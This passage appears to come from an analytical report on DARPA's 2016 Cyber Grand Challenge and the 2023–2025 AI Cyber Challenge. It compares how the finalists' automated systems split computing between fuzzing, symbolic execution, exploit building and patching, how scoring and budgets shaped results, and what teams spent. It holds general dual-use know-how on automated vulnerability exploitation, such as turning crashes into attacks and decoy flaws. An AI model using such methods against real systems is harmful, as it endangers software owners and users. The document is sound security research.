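fuzyll identified another weakness: a team lost security points only if a rival found a flaw. Unlike in the qualifier, a system could leave a known flaw in place and pay nothing. Price and colleagues accept that using the organizers' own attacks in the final might have encouraged teams to defend more, and shown better how well they could patch. fuzyll still considered the design sound, because the teams that scored consistently needed both a working patch and a proof of the flaw.

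Teams also had reason to doubt the measurements. Price and colleagues concede that the organizers were too vague about what they measured, partly to stop teams from gaming the score, and that some teams misjudged the overhead of their patches as a result. Shellphish compared availability scores from each challenge's first round, when every team was running the same unpatched program. The averages should have been equal, but they ranged from 0.9824 for Shellphish to 0.9985 for CSDS.

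In *DARPA CGC Recap* (2017), a mailing-list discussion of the contest, Ryan Stortz pointed out that the public material lacked both the code that measured the scores and the operating-system kernel from the final. Without them, outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a team's availability loss came from its patch and how much from the measurement.

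## How the 2016 finalists used their machines, and what the results show

The top three systems in the 2016 final were ForAllSecure's Mayhem, TECHx's Xandra, and Shellphish's Mechanical Phish. They searched for flaws in similar ways but had very different policies for installing patches, and those policies probably affected the ranking more than the search methods did.

### Dividing the rack

Each rack had 1,280 processor cores, or ten per processor. *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, a set of slides by TECHx member Davidson, and *Mechanical Phish*, by another team (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), both give this figure. Over the nine-hour final, that is about 144 core-hours for each of the 82 challenges.

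Several jobs competed for these cores, including fuzzing and symbolic execution. Symbolic execution could solve for a password that a fuzzer would almost never guess, but it was slow, and the number of paths through a program multiplied at every branch. Other jobs turned crashes into working attacks, built patches, and tested both.

TECHx gave 80% of Xandra's resources to offense, 10% to defense and 10% to management, according to Davidson. If these shares refer to cores, they come to 1,024, 128 and 128. Workers took a new task from a common pool whenever they were free, which balanced the load automatically.

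Some of the 80% served defense. Xandra passed the locations of confirmed crashes to its patching tools, which could then add checks at those exact points in the program.

Much of Xandra's search started from recorded network traffic. The organizers' test requests used many of a program's features, so they were good starting points for a fuzzer. But *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, an account by GrammaTech, one of the two organizations behind TECHx, explains that each program could soon have thousands of recordings, most of them repetitive. Xandra therefore ran each recording through a modified copy of AFL, an open-source fuzzer, and kept only those that reached new code. This filtering mattered most for its symbolic execution engine, which was too slow to spend time on repeats.

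Some recordings failed when Xandra replayed them. For example, a program might give each user a random login code and ask for it back, so replaying an old code would only produce an error. To fix such a recording, Xandra looked for text that appeared in both the recorded request and the recorded reply but not in the new reply. It then tried replacements from the new reply until the replay got further into the program.

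Mechanical Phish allocated processors and memory by priority, not in fixed shares. Its scheduler started the highest-priority waiting jobs first and continued down the list until either ran out. When a more important job arrived, the scheduler killed less important ones to make room. Building an attack from an unreliable crash had low priority, for example, and analyzing a program that had left the game had none.

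Mechanical Phish also began its search with AFL. Symbolic execution then traced only the inputs that AFL had marked as interesting and solved for new inputs that would branch off into unexplored code, which AFL mutated further. Mechanical Phish had two tools for turning a crash into an attack. The fast one changed the input one byte at a time to see which bytes controlled the processor, and the slower one used symbolic execution for harder cases. Another tool looked for inputs that leaked secret data without causing a crash.

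Mayhem moved resources toward programs in which it kept finding bugs. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018), an article by ForAllSecure's chief executive, says the company designed it this way because the team did not know whether DARPA would release 10 programs or 1,000. Fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution found 33%. These figures understate the value of symbolic execution, because it often reached a promising part of the code before the fuzzer took over and found the bug.

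Team Shellphish reports that all seven finalists used AFL, so their machines were probably more likely to find the same flaws than seven unrelated designs would have been.

### Deciding when to patch

Mechanical Phish could patch a program without identifying its flaws. It applied general protections, such as scrambling the return addresses that attackers try to overwrite and blocking any output that contained four consecutive bytes of the secret data. Shellphish had planned to add repairs for specific flaws but did not have enough people to finish them. Because the general protections did not depend on hours of fuzzing, they probably used little of the rack's computing power.

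For each program, Mechanical Phish built up to three patched versions and submitted the one with the shortest predicted run time. That version also included optimizations to the original code, which often canceled out the overhead of the protections.

Mechanical Phish tested its patches only by checking that the patched program did not crash on a few fixed inputs. In earlier trials, fewer than 2% of patches had broken a program or slowed it too much, so the team saw little need for more testing. In the final, it produced patches for 78 of the 82 challenges and had to withdraw 17 of them, 10 because they broke the program and 7 because they slowed it down.

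A few hours before the final, Shellphish decided to patch everything. Its system submitted a patch in the second round of each challenge, or in the third if it had an attack ready, so that the attack could run first. Based on the qualifier and its own success with practice programs, the team expected rivals to break about 70% of the challenges, but they broke 24%.

Mayhem was far more selective, patching only 10 programs by Team Shellphish's count. It generated its own tests for each program, used them to compare several candidate patches, and decided whether to install any of them. Brumley says a patch with 5% overhead might not be worth installing unless someone seemed to be attacking the program.

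TECHx has said less about Xandra's policy. Team Shellphish guessed that Xandra patched a program only when it detected a break-in. This seems unlikely, because Davidson's figures show that Xandra lost 13,441 points by patching programs that no rival ever broke.

Price and colleagues describe the policies of three teams without naming them. One generally waited for signs of a break-in, a second replaced all but three of its programs, and a third replaced about half of its programs whether or not anyone had attacked. Kerner (2016) reports in *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Ends With Mayhem* that the seven systems produced 421 replacement programs. Shellphish made 107 submissions and CodeJitsu made 108, which suggests that these two teams accounted for about half of the total.

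### Scores and successful attacks

The table combines the final scores with Team Shellphish's attack counts. A successful attack is one team breaking one rival's copy of a program in one round. The last column counts a team's program once for each round in which at least one rival broke it.

| System (team) | Final score | Successful attacks | Challenges it broke | Times rivals broke in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
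| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | 187 | 11 | 160 |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | 214 | 4 | 61 |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | 402 | 15 | 68 |
| Rubeus (DeepRed) | 251,759 | 265 | 6 | 87 |
| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | 392 | 9 | 104 |
| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | 22 | 2 | 189 |
| Crspy (disekt) | 236,248 | 210 | 6 | 127 |

The winner, Mayhem, scored only 14% more than the last-place team. It ranked sixth of seven in both attack and defense, but first in availability.

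Xandra exploited only four challenges but made more than 50 successful attacks on each, twice as many per challenge as Mechanical Phish. GrammaTech attributes this to speed, because an attack that is ready early can run against six rivals for many rounds.

Together, the seven systems broke 20 challenges, most of which had simple flaws. *Re: DARPA CGC Recap* (Auto, 2017) quotes the organizer Chris Eagle as saying that most of the flaws were stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a temporary storage area. In at least 5 of the 20, a system found a flaw that the organizers had not intended. In Eagle's opinion, only one successful attack truly corrupted the heap, the area for longer-lived data, where each program used its own unfamiliar memory manager.

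One system also proved a version of a famous flaw in the Sendmail mail server that researchers had studied because automated tools could not find it. Walker called this "a huge thing" in Communications of the ACM.

Turning a crash into an attack was a major bottleneck. Mechanical Phish found crashes that looked exploitable in more than 40 programs but built working attacks for only 15. Part of the shortfall came from a line of code, left in by accident, that stopped one tool from working on challenges made up of several programs. The team suspects that scheduling faults caused the rest. The method was also limited, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues write, because Mechanical Phish could not go back and prepare a program's memory before triggering a bug, as human attackers often do. It depended on the fuzzer producing a crash with the memory already prepared.

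A study of ordinary software found a similar gap. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon ran an earlier Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux. Brumley reports that it found 13,875 new bugs but only 250 attacks that would have given control of a command line. Each bug cost 28 cents to find, while each attack cost $21, or 75 times as much.

Systems also wasted attacks. One team put a fake flaw in most of its patches. The flaw looked real in common analysis tools but was unreachable on the contest's hardware, and several rivals attacked it. At least twice, another system replaced a working attack with a random guess, which failed.

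After scoring, one team's attacks put the victim's program into an endless loop, which used up processor time on the victim's host and could slow its other programs. The attack counts do not include this damage, and Price and colleagues did not measure how many points rivals lost because of it.

### The system that did nothing

A system that neither attacked nor patched would have placed highly in the final. It would have earned 200 points for each challenge in each round, or 100 if a rival broke in.

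fuzyll went through the contest data and assumed that any attack that worked against any team in a round would also have worked against the idle system. Adding up the challenges in play over all 96 rounds gives 1,422 chances to score. The idle system's total of 258,500 implies that rivals had a working attack on 259 of those occasions:

score = 200 × 1,422 − 100 × 259 = 258,500

That is enough for third place and $750,000. Team Shellphish made the harsher assumption that once anyone had broken a challenge, the idle system would also have lost it in every later round. Under that assumption, the idle system would still have scored 255,678 points, just ahead of Mechanical Phish.

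Both calculations could be too generous. A system might have built an attack only after all its rivals had patched. Such an attack would have worked on an unpatched program but never succeeded in the contest. Team Shellphish doubts that this happened much, because Mayhem left most of its programs unpatched and would have been vulnerable. fuzyll suggested testing this directly by running every submitted attack against the original programs. This looks feasible, since Eagle wrote in *DARPA CGC Recap* that most of the successful attacks would run on publicly available virtual machines.

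fuzyll also assumed perfect availability, which no team got even before patching. With the average that Shellphish received for unpatched programs, 0.9824, the idle system would have scored about 253,950 and slipped to fourth, just behind the real Mechanical Phish. With any other team's average, it would have stayed third.

The idle system would have done well mainly because attacks were rare. Rivals had a working attack on only 18% of the occasions when a program was in play. The rest of the time, an unpatched program was as good as a perfectly patched one.

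The patches still seem to have helped. Rivals broke into Xandra's programs 61 times and Mechanical Phish's 68 times, about three quarters less often than the 259 times they broke into the idle system's. Davidson reports that a rival got past Xandra's defenses only once. The other 60 break-ins therefore probably happened before Xandra had installed a patch or on programs it never patched. For Xandra at least, patching sooner would have prevented more break-ins than making the patches stronger.

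### What patching cost

Davidson calculated how many points each team gained or lost by patching, and separated the challenges that some team broke from those that none did.

| System | Challenges nobody broke | Challenges somebody broke | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | −477 | +8,849 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | −13,441 | +15,071 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | −25,308 | +13,162 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | −10,901 | +473 | −10,429 |
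| Galactica | −25,385 | +8,188 | −17,197 |
| Jima | −10,903 | +244 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | −27,971 | +3,280 | −24,690 |

Only the top two systems gained from patching. The seven teams together lost about 114,000 points on challenges that nobody broke and gained about 49,000 on the rest.

Mayhem had the best result by far because it made so few unnecessary patches. It finished 8,006 points ahead of Xandra. If Mayhem had never patched anything and all else had stayed the same, Xandra would have won by a few hundred points.

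Mechanical Phish lost around 17,000 points to the downtime that followed its submissions. A bug caused some of this loss by making it submit several patches for the same program in different rounds. But it lost more than 25,000 points on unbroken challenges alone, so patches that slowed or broke a program probably account for much of the rest.

The worst episode began in round 39, when Mechanical Phish patched one program and the measured performance of all its other patched programs fell sharply. It responded by withdrawing every patch, which caused more downtime. According to fuzyll's figures, it scored 3,808 points over rounds 40 to 42, while an idle system would have scored 8,700. Without this episode, it would have beaten the idle system in both calculations.

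Team Shellphish blames the scoring for the collapse. Price and colleagues write that at least two teams slowed their own programs by installing flawed patches that overloaded the shared host. Both explanations could be right. All of a team's programs ran on one host, so a bad patch to one program could slow the others, and the scoring system penalized the team for every program that slowed.

Shellphish recalculated its score under other policies:

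| Policy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch everything (what it did) | 254,452 | Third |
| Never patch | 267,065 | Second |
| Patch only after launching its own attack | 271,506 | First |

The gain from never patching, 12,613 points, is close to the 12,146 calculated from Davidson's figures, so two rival teams roughly agree on how many points the patching policy lost.

The best policy was to patch a program only if Mechanical Phish could break it. There was then a good chance that a rival could too, so the patch was probably worth a round of downtime. Programs it could not break were probably safe for the moment. This policy did not require detecting break-ins, which Shellphish had found very difficult.

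The first-place result is uncertain, though. The calculated score is only 1,464 points, or about 0.5%, above Mayhem's, and teams' average availability for identical unpatched programs varied by more than that. The calculation also assumes that rivals would have behaved the same way, although they could have responded differently if Mechanical Phish had patched at different times. The broader finding that patching less would have gained Shellphish many points is much more reliable.

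### How Mayhem won after it broke down

Mayhem failed about halfway through the contest. It was taking too long to receive data from the game, according to fuzyll. Its last successful attack came in round 49, and it played almost no part afterwards.

Mayhem still earned points because the programs it was defending ran on a separate host and kept working. In fuzyll's data, its score in every round from 71 to 94 is exactly what a system that did nothing would have received.

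Adding up those data before and after the failure shows how little this cost:

| System | Rounds 0–49 | Rounds 50–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 145,014 | 125,028 |
| Xandra | 135,470 | 126,566 |
| Mechanical Phish | 131,544 | 122,908 |
| Rubeus | 128,596 | 123,163 |
| Galactica | 124,852 | 122,682 |
| Jima | 123,425 | 123,012 |
| Crspy | 123,228 | 113,020 |
| Idle system (calculated) | 133,200 | 125,300 |

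Mayhem led Xandra by 9,544 points when Mayhem's attacks stopped. Over the next 46 rounds, Xandra was the only system to outscore Mayhem, and it narrowed the gap by only 1,538 points. The other five systems kept attacking and patching but scored less than Mayhem, even though Mayhem was barely running.

Mechanical Phish and Galactica earned points from attacks in the second half. Mechanical Phish had 196 of its 402 successful attacks after the first 49 rounds, and Galactica had 333 of its 392. But they lost more points to downtime and poorly performing patches than they gained from attacks, while Mayhem was no longer losing any points to new patches.

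In the first half, Mayhem broke 10 challenges, more than any other system, and lost few points to patching. Team Shellphish thinks Mayhem might have dominated the contest if it had kept running. The first-half scores make that plausible, although Mayhem's lead over the idle system had mostly stopped growing by round 40, well before its last attack.

### Whether hardware was the limit

No team appears to have lost the contest for lack of processors. Xandra came second while drawing the least power of the seven finalists, according to *Xandra* (Nguyen-Tuong, Davidson and Hiser, 2018). The racks were identical, so it probably used its processors less heavily than its rivals did. Mayhem won despite being inactive for nearly half the final. Mechanical Phish, which broke the most challenges, left part of its rack unused because of a scheduling fault, and a bug stopped it from analyzing network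 traffic after round 15.

In tests, Mechanical Phish kept attacking and patching even with up to two thirds of its cluster down. The tests don't show that it would have found as many flaws with only a third of the hardware.

Some evidence, however, suggests that hardware limited the finalists' results. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that during testing, their processes regularly ran out of memory and heavy workloads made whole servers unresponsive. Challenges also stayed in play for only about 100 minutes on average, so a system with twice the processors might have found some flaws in time to use them. Rerunning the final with larger or smaller racks would settle the matter, but nobody has published such a test. Shellphish released its whole system, and the challenges are public, so someone could run at least part of that experiment.

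The archive may also contain a rough record of each rack's workload, because fuzyll found logs of cooling power and water temperature for each one. These logs could show which systems were busy and when, but not whether a processor was working on an attack or a patch.

### What the final shows about attack and defense

Teams probably devoted far more computing power to attack than to defense. If every team had divided its cores as TECHx reportedly did, each program would have faced six rivals with 1,024 attacking cores each, or 6,144 in total, while its owner had 128 for defense, a ratio of 48 to 1. Each team could also use the results of a single search against all six rivals.

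Attackers broke only a quarter of the challenges. Most programs would have survived with no defense at all, because nobody managed to build a working attack against them in the time available. The low number of successful attacks therefore doesn't show that the defenses were effective with little overhead. Better attack software on the same hardware could have reversed the result.

The attack counts also have a weakness, because systems could learn from rivals' attacks on them. In *DARPA CGC Recap*, Dave Aitel complained that this makes it hard to tell what a system found from what it saw another system use. A challenge that four teams broke may represent fewer than four independent discoveries.

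The scores are even harder to interpret. *CGC Wrapup Video*, a post on the same mailing list, argues that performance counted for so much that the totals show little about which systems could break or secure which programs. Mayhem ranked sixth in both attack and defense, which supports that argument.

The programs were also much simpler than ordinary software. Their operating system offered only seven basic services, such as sending and receiving data, while Linux has more than 300. Most were small and compiled without optimization, which made them easier to analyze and rewrite. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compare the finalists to the first self-driving cars, which raced in a desert and would have struggled in a city. They doubt that their own patching method would work well on large programs.

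### Mayhem against human teams

The day after the final, Mayhem entered DEF CON's capture-the-flag contest against 14 human teams. The organizers had adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge's format so that the winning machine could take part. Walker said in DARPA's announcement that any result except last place would be shocking.

Mayhem came last with 72,047 points, just behind the next team's 73,368. The winners, a Carnegie Mellon team that Brumley also advised, scored 113,555. Brumley says Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days. It once built an attack from a line of code that the Carnegie Mellon team had suspected but could not exploit.

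The human teams and the machines did not have matched resources. The humans had their own tools and years of experience, so the result cannot show how much computing a machine would need to equal a person. Some human teams also had machine help. Shellphish's human players let Mechanical Phish use their interactions with the programs as starting points for its search, and the machine then produced more than half of the vulnerabilities found by the combined team, which finished tenth.

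## From a closed sandbox to money budgets, 2023 to 2025

At the start of its second contest, DARPA gave every team identical, isolated machines, much as it had at the end of the first. Between the 2024 semifinal and the 2025 final, it replaced the machines with two sums of money, and each team decided what to buy.

The second contest also had to ration a new resource, the use of language models. DARPA (2023) announced that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would provide credits for their language models and for computing. These companies run their most capable models on their own servers, which customers reach over the internet. DARPA could not put such a model in a rack on a stage, so it could not isolate the contest completely, as it had in 2016.

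### The semifinal sandbox

DARPA ran the semifinal itself in August 2024, using code that the teams had submitted by mid-July. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) allotted each system three nodes, each with 64 vCPUs, 256 GB of memory and 2.4 TB of storage. Cloud companies rent out processors in units called vCPUs, or virtual processors. Most modern cores can run two streams of instructions at once, though at less than double the speed, and a vCPU is usually one of those streams. Each system's 192 vCPUs were therefore probably closer to 96 cores.

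| | 2016 final, one team | 2024 semifinal, one team |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 1,280 cores | 192 vCPUs |
| Memory | 16 TB | 768 GB |
| Storage | 128 TB | 7.2 TB |
| Processor time per challenge | 144 core-hours | 768 vCPU-hours |

The semifinal cluster was much smaller than a 2016 rack but had more time for each challenge. Under DARPA's instructions, which the finalist Theori later published with its code, each system worked on one challenge at a time in four-hour rounds, while the 2016 systems had to cover 82 challenges in about nine hours. DARPA wiped the working storage between rounds, so a system that finished early could not use the spare time on the next challenge.

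Each system could also spend $100 per challenge on language models, according to the security firm Trail of Bits (2024). With five challenges, each team had $500 in total. Every request had to pass through a relay that DARPA controlled, and the systems had no other internet access.

The relay also limited how fast a system could use each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, had a limit of 80,000 tokens per minute. Tokens are the word fragments by which providers measure and bill usage. Over four hours that allowed 19.2 million tokens, so a system using only this model would run out of money before time only if the average price was above about $5.20 per million tokens. The limits applied to each model separately, so a system could use more tokens per minute by spreading its requests over several models.

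DARPA banned custom models, including commercial ones that a team had trained further. It explained in the guide that it wanted to find out what the companies' general-purpose models could do and to keep common computing resources available to every team.

### What the semifinal systems found

The organizers had planted 59 vulnerabilities in five projects: the Linux kernel, the automation server Jenkins, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3 and the document tool Apache Tika. The systems found 22 of them (37%) and patched 15 (25%). One team also found a real flaw that was previously unknown. DARPA published the numbers found and patched. The total of 59 comes from *Two-year Recap* (lkmidas, 2025), an account by a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug.

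The 37% is a combined figure for all the entrants. DARPA (2024) tested nearly 40 systems on the same challenges and counted a flaw as found if any one of them found it, so a typical system must have done considerably worse. The standard of proof was also stricter in one respect than in the 2025 final, because a system had to identify which change to the source code had introduced the flaw as well as provide the crashing input. A system that could crash a program without identifying that change may have got no credit.

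It is hard to tell how much the resource limits contributed to the low number. Trail of Bits wrote before the event that looser limits would let systems find deeper and more complex flaws. But 42-b3yond-6ug failed completely on one or two challenges because its system could not build the programs, which it had to do before fuzzing them. Extra model credits would not have helped on those challenges. According to lkmidas, the team concluded that it needed far more testing.

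### Why DARPA loosened the rules

Zhang and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the number of teams. DARPA needed strict uniformity to run nearly 40 unfamiliar systems on shared infrastructure. With only seven teams left, it could let each one install its own system on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and choose its own machines.

Cost may have mattered too. Giving all 42 original teams the final's budget of $135,000 each would have cost up to $5.7 million, compared with $945,000 for the seven finalists.

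Separate accounts also weakened one of the reasons for banning custom models. A team that ran a large custom model in the final would use only its own computing budget.

### Three rehearsals and a final

DARPA held three unscored exhibition rounds before the scored round. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) gives the budgets and deadlines for the first two, and *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), a Trail of Bits talk about its system, gives the number of challenges in the second and third.

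| Round (2025) | Azure computing | Model credits | Challenges | Time per challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibition 1, April 1 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 2 | 48 hours |
| Exhibition 2, May 6 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 18 | 8 hours for a code change, 24 for a full scan |
| Exhibition 3, June 5 | Not set as of April | Not set as of April | 26 | Not set as of April |
| Final, June 26 | $85,000 | $50,000 | 53 | 6 hours for a code change, 12 for a full scan |

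The third round's budget was probably larger than the second's. The first two rounds had equal budgets, but Zhang and colleagues write that budgets rose over the exhibition rounds.

A full scan covers a whole codebase, while a code-change challenge covers only flaws that a proposed change introduces or exposes. In the first round, Trail of Bits needed about $1,000 of its $30,000 to find and patch a flaw in both challenges. In the second round, its system crashed after 3 of the 18 challenges because of a problem with the length of a filename.

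Teams also learned from the rehearsals which limits they were likely to hit. In the second round, 42-b3yond-6ug began to hit rate limits on its language model queries and had to ration requests among the parts of its system. It also found that running a fixed number of machines no longer made sense, so it had to learn to add and remove Azure machines automatically and decide which parts of its system should grow with the workload. Teams didn't need to do this in 2016, when the number of nodes was fixed at 64.

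### Two budgets that could not be combined

In the final, each team had $85,000 for Azure cloud computing and $50,000 for commercial language models. Teams could not move money between the two budgets.

The Azure budget covered everything charged to the team's account for that round, including virtual machines, storage and graphics processors. DARPA's wording of the rule made no exception for idle machines, so the cost of keeping 100 machines running between challenges came out of the budget.

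DARPA charged model use at the providers' public list prices, which kept private discounts from giving any team an advantage. The providers still limited how fast a team could use each model, so a team with $50,000 could not necessarily spend it all in an afternoon.

DARPA has also said that three model companies each donated $50,000 in credits per team, for a total of $150,000, although the contest rules let each team use only $50,000. Teams were free to choose among the providers, so each company most likely donated enough to cover a team's full budget in case the team used only its models. The remaining credits may have gone unused or supported the exhibition rounds.

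During a round, teams could not use outside computers or private online services unless the organizers had approved them. Their systems could reach the approved models, the contest's server and whatever they needed to download to build the challenges.

These limits applied only during rounds. For development, DARPA gave each team another $100,000 of Azure computing to cover the whole finals period. Teams could add to this, and each had won $2 million in the semifinal. At least two finalists, Trail of Bits and 42-b3yond-6ug, had also received $1 million each when DARPA funded seven small businesses in March 2024. As in 2016, the teams competed with equal resources but prepared with different amounts.

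### Custom models

DARPA lifted the ban on custom models for the final, but the organizers had to approve each model at least seven days before a round and be able to reproduce it. Teams had to release the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and give the organizers access to the training data. A model that worked as a lookup table of known flaws could get a team disqualified.

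Teams could train a model anywhere but had to run it on Azure during the round, so the cost of running it came out of the $85,000 for computing. The $50,000 of credits paid only for commercial models.

This arrangement favored commercial models. Suppose a team could do the same work with $5,000 of commercial model use or $3,000 of graphics processors running its own model. The processors would take $3,000 away from fuzzing, while the commercial model would use credits that the team could spend on nothing else. Unless the team expected to run out of credits, it should have chosen the commercial model, even though it cost more.

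Few teams used custom models. Zhang and colleagues report that two teams trained open models further and only one used the result in the final. That team was Team Atlanta, the eventual winner, whose custom model helped to generate patches. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of interest to the uncertainty and expense of training a model and the difficulty of getting suitable data. The separate budgets probably also discouraged teams from using custom models.

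### What happened when the money ran out

If a team exceeded either budget, nothing it submitted afterwards counted toward its score. A system that spent $50,001 on models could still have $60,000 of computing left and fuzzers finding new crashes, but those crashes would earn no points. A well-designed system would therefore stop calling models just before the limit and continue with fuzzing alone.

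Teams therefore needed reliable accounting. DARPA calculated model spending from usage records that the teams' own systems sent in. Team Atlanta routed all its model requests through one program, which logged them and kept the total within budget.

The rule also gave teams a reason to hold money back. A system that spent money on computing at twice the average rate would run out after about 71 of the final's 143 hours and earn nothing for the rest. DARPA had promised to announce, at least 30 days ahead, how many challenges of each type there would be and the maximum number that would be active at once. It kept the programs secret, and their sizes differed greatly. The image library libexif has about 16,000 lines of code, while Wireshark has 4.9 million.

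The number of harnesses also varied. The video decoder dav1d came with 1 and Wireshark with 47. Fuzzing every harness with the same number of processors for the same time would cost 47 times as much for Wireshark as for dav1d.

A rough calculation shows how large a reserve this uncertainty could justify. Suppose that the computing cost of a challenge has an average of m and a standard deviation that is also m, and that a system cannot adjust its spending as it goes. For 53 independent challenges, the average total is 53m and the standard deviation is √53 × m, or about 7.3m. To leave a margin of two standard deviations, the system needs:

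53m + 14.6m ≤ $85,000

This gives an average of at most about $1,260 per challenge, compared with $1,604 under an equal split. The system would finish with about $18,000 unspent on average, or 22% of the budget. A system that tracks its spending needs a smaller reserve, because it can start cautiously and spend more freely as fewer challenges remain. Leftover money earned no points, so there was good reason to spend it. DARPA considered a separate honor for efficient use of resources, but it would not have affected the ranking.

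### Deadlines and falling scores

The final also had a rule that pushed teams to spend quickly. A proof of vulnerability or a patch lost value steadily from the moment the challenge opened:

fraction of full value = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

| Time after opening | Full scan (12 hours) | Code change (6 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 100% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 96% | 92% |
| 3 hours | 88% | 75% |
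| 6 hours | 75% | 50% |
| 12 hours | 50% | Closed |

Submissions made after the deadline scored nothing. If a system submitted more than one scoring patch for the same flaw, the last one generally counted, at its lower value. Replacing a patch from the first hour of a full scan with a better one in the ninth would cut the value from 96% to 63%. This was worthwhile only if the first patch had a good chance of being wrong.

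These incentives were compatible with keeping a reserve because each challenge was timed separately. A system could set aside money for later challenges and still spend each challenge's share as early as possible.

Cloud computing made this easier because renting 60 machines for one hour costs about the same as renting 10 machines for six. If finding a flaw takes 60 machine-hours of fuzzing and the work divides perfectly, 60 machines find it in one hour instead of six. In a full scan, the proof is then worth 96% of its full value instead of 75%. A 2016 team could not give up machine time later in the day to get more machines earlier.

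In practice, the work does not divide perfectly among machines. Each new machine takes time to start and needs a copy of the program, and just building Wireshark took up to about eight minutes. Fuzzers also work from inputs they found earlier, so 60 machines running for one hour may find less than 10 machines running for six hours. Model providers' rate limits prevented teams from speeding up model use in the same way.

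### How much the budgets could buy

The two budgets were generous compared with the semifinal's. Averages for the final are:

| | Computing | Models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per challenge (53) | $1,604 | $943 | $2,547 |
| Per hour (142.7) | $596 | $350 | $946 |

A team had 100 times as much for models in total as in the semifinal, and about nine times as much per challenge.

Counts of the challenges differ. Zhang and colleagues count 53, but 5 of these had no harness and earned no points. DARPA had said in advance that such challenges would be optional and would get no extra budget. A system that ignored them had about $2,810 for each of the other 48. lkmidas counts 60 tasks in total, which would lower the average to $2,250.

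Challenges also overlapped. The organizers released them in seven groups, and all those in a group arrived together. The 48 scored challenges comprised 16 full scans and 32 code changes, so their time windows added up to 384 hours:

16 × 12 + 32 × 6 = 384

Dividing the model budget by this total gives $130 for each hour that a system could spend on a challenge, compared with $25 in the semifinal. The final's longer deadlines limited the increase in this hourly figure to about fivefold.

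Comparing the $85,000 computing budget with the 2016 machines requires a price per core-hour. A 2016 rack had 1,280 cores and ran for about 9.2 hours, or roughly 11,800 core-hours. A team could buy that many with $85,000 if each cost no more than $7.22. Ordinary cloud processors cost far less, but the exact price depends on the machine type, region and rental terms, so the table uses three assumed prices to show the range.

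| Assumed price per vCPU-hour | vCPU-hours for $85,000 | Average number running for 142.7 hours | Multiple of a 2016 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 1,700,000 | 11,900 | 144 |
| $0.10 | 850,000 | 6,000 | 72 |
| $0.20 | 425,000 | 3,000 | 36 |

The last column treats a vCPU as equal to a 2016 core. If two vCPUs count as one core, the multiples fall by half, to between 18 and 72, but newer cores are generally faster. Teams also had to pay for storage and other services, so they could not have spent the whole budget on processors.

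A 2025 team had far more processor time than a 2016 team, even by the most cautious of these figures. At $0.10 per vCPU-hour, an equal share of the budget would buy about 16,000 vCPU-hours for each challenge, compared with 144 core-hours in 2016. But the 2025 challenges were also much larger. Running 16 vCPUs on each of Wireshark's 47 harnesses for 12 hours would take about 9,000 vCPU-hours, more than half of that share. The 2016 programs were small, and teams did not have to spend several minutes building them.

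### What money equalizes and what hardware equalizes

Identical hardware gives every team the same capacity for each kind of work, while identical budgets let each team choose its own mix. A 2016 team whose task needed more than 256 GB of memory had to divide the task among nodes, whereas a 2025 team could rent a larger machine. The 2025 team could also rent fewer CPUs and more GPUs to run its own model.

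Teams could make a similar choice among commercial models. Suppose that an expensive model charges $5 for an attempt at a patch and succeeds 60% of the time, while a cheap one charges $0.50 and succeeds 20% of the time. Ten attempts with the cheap model cost as much as one with the expensive model. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 ≈ 89%

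The cheap model is then the better purchase, provided the system can identify which attempt worked. But the attempts may not be independent, because a model may repeat the same mistake about a flaw ten times. In that case, the expensive model could be worth its price.

The finalists chose models in different ways. According to Zhang and colleagues, Trail of Bits avoided the most advanced reasoning models because it believed mid-priced ones were good enough if the system broke the problem into small steps. The team Lacrosse started with cheaper models and moved to more expensive ones when the cheaper ones failed. Equal budgets let such strategies compete, while a rule giving every team the same number of requests to the same model would have prevented them.

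A team in 2025 could also turn off its machines and spend the money on a harder challenge later, whereas a team in 2016 lost an hour of computing if its rack stood idle for an hour. The money budget rewarded good budgeting and skill with cloud services, so the final partly measured skills that had little to do with finding or fixing flaws. Hardware budgets have a milder version of the same problem, as Shellphish's scheduling fault showed in 2016.

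A hardware allowance means roughly the same thing years later. Someone who wants to repeat the 2016 final can find out what was in a rack and assemble an equivalent. Repeating the 2025 final with another $50,000 of model credits could give a very different result, because providers change their prices and replace their models. A fair repeat would need the same model versions at 2025 prices. For the semifinal, DARPA specified exact versions of most of the models, which makes the conditions easier to describe, but not easier to recreate once a provider retires a version.

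Dollars are still the more convenient unit for studying the offense-defense balance, because a single dollar figure can combine processors, memory and language models, while a result in core-hours leaves out the models. But the dollar figure needs a date, and an attacker who pays different prices would have a different cost even with the same methods.

A spending limit also gives teams equal budgets but lets them spend different amounts. In 2016 each team received a whole rack whether it needed one or not. The 2025 teams could leave money unspent, and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts their combined spending at $359,000, or 38% of the $945,000 available.

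## What the 2025 finalists spent and what stopped them

The seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge left most of their money unspent, especially their model credits. Program manager Andrew Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, put their combined spending on language models at $82,000 out of $350,000, or 23%. Some of the money was left over only because several systems broke down partway through the final and stopped spending, so the unspent amount overstates how much the teams had to spare.

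### Spending and final scores

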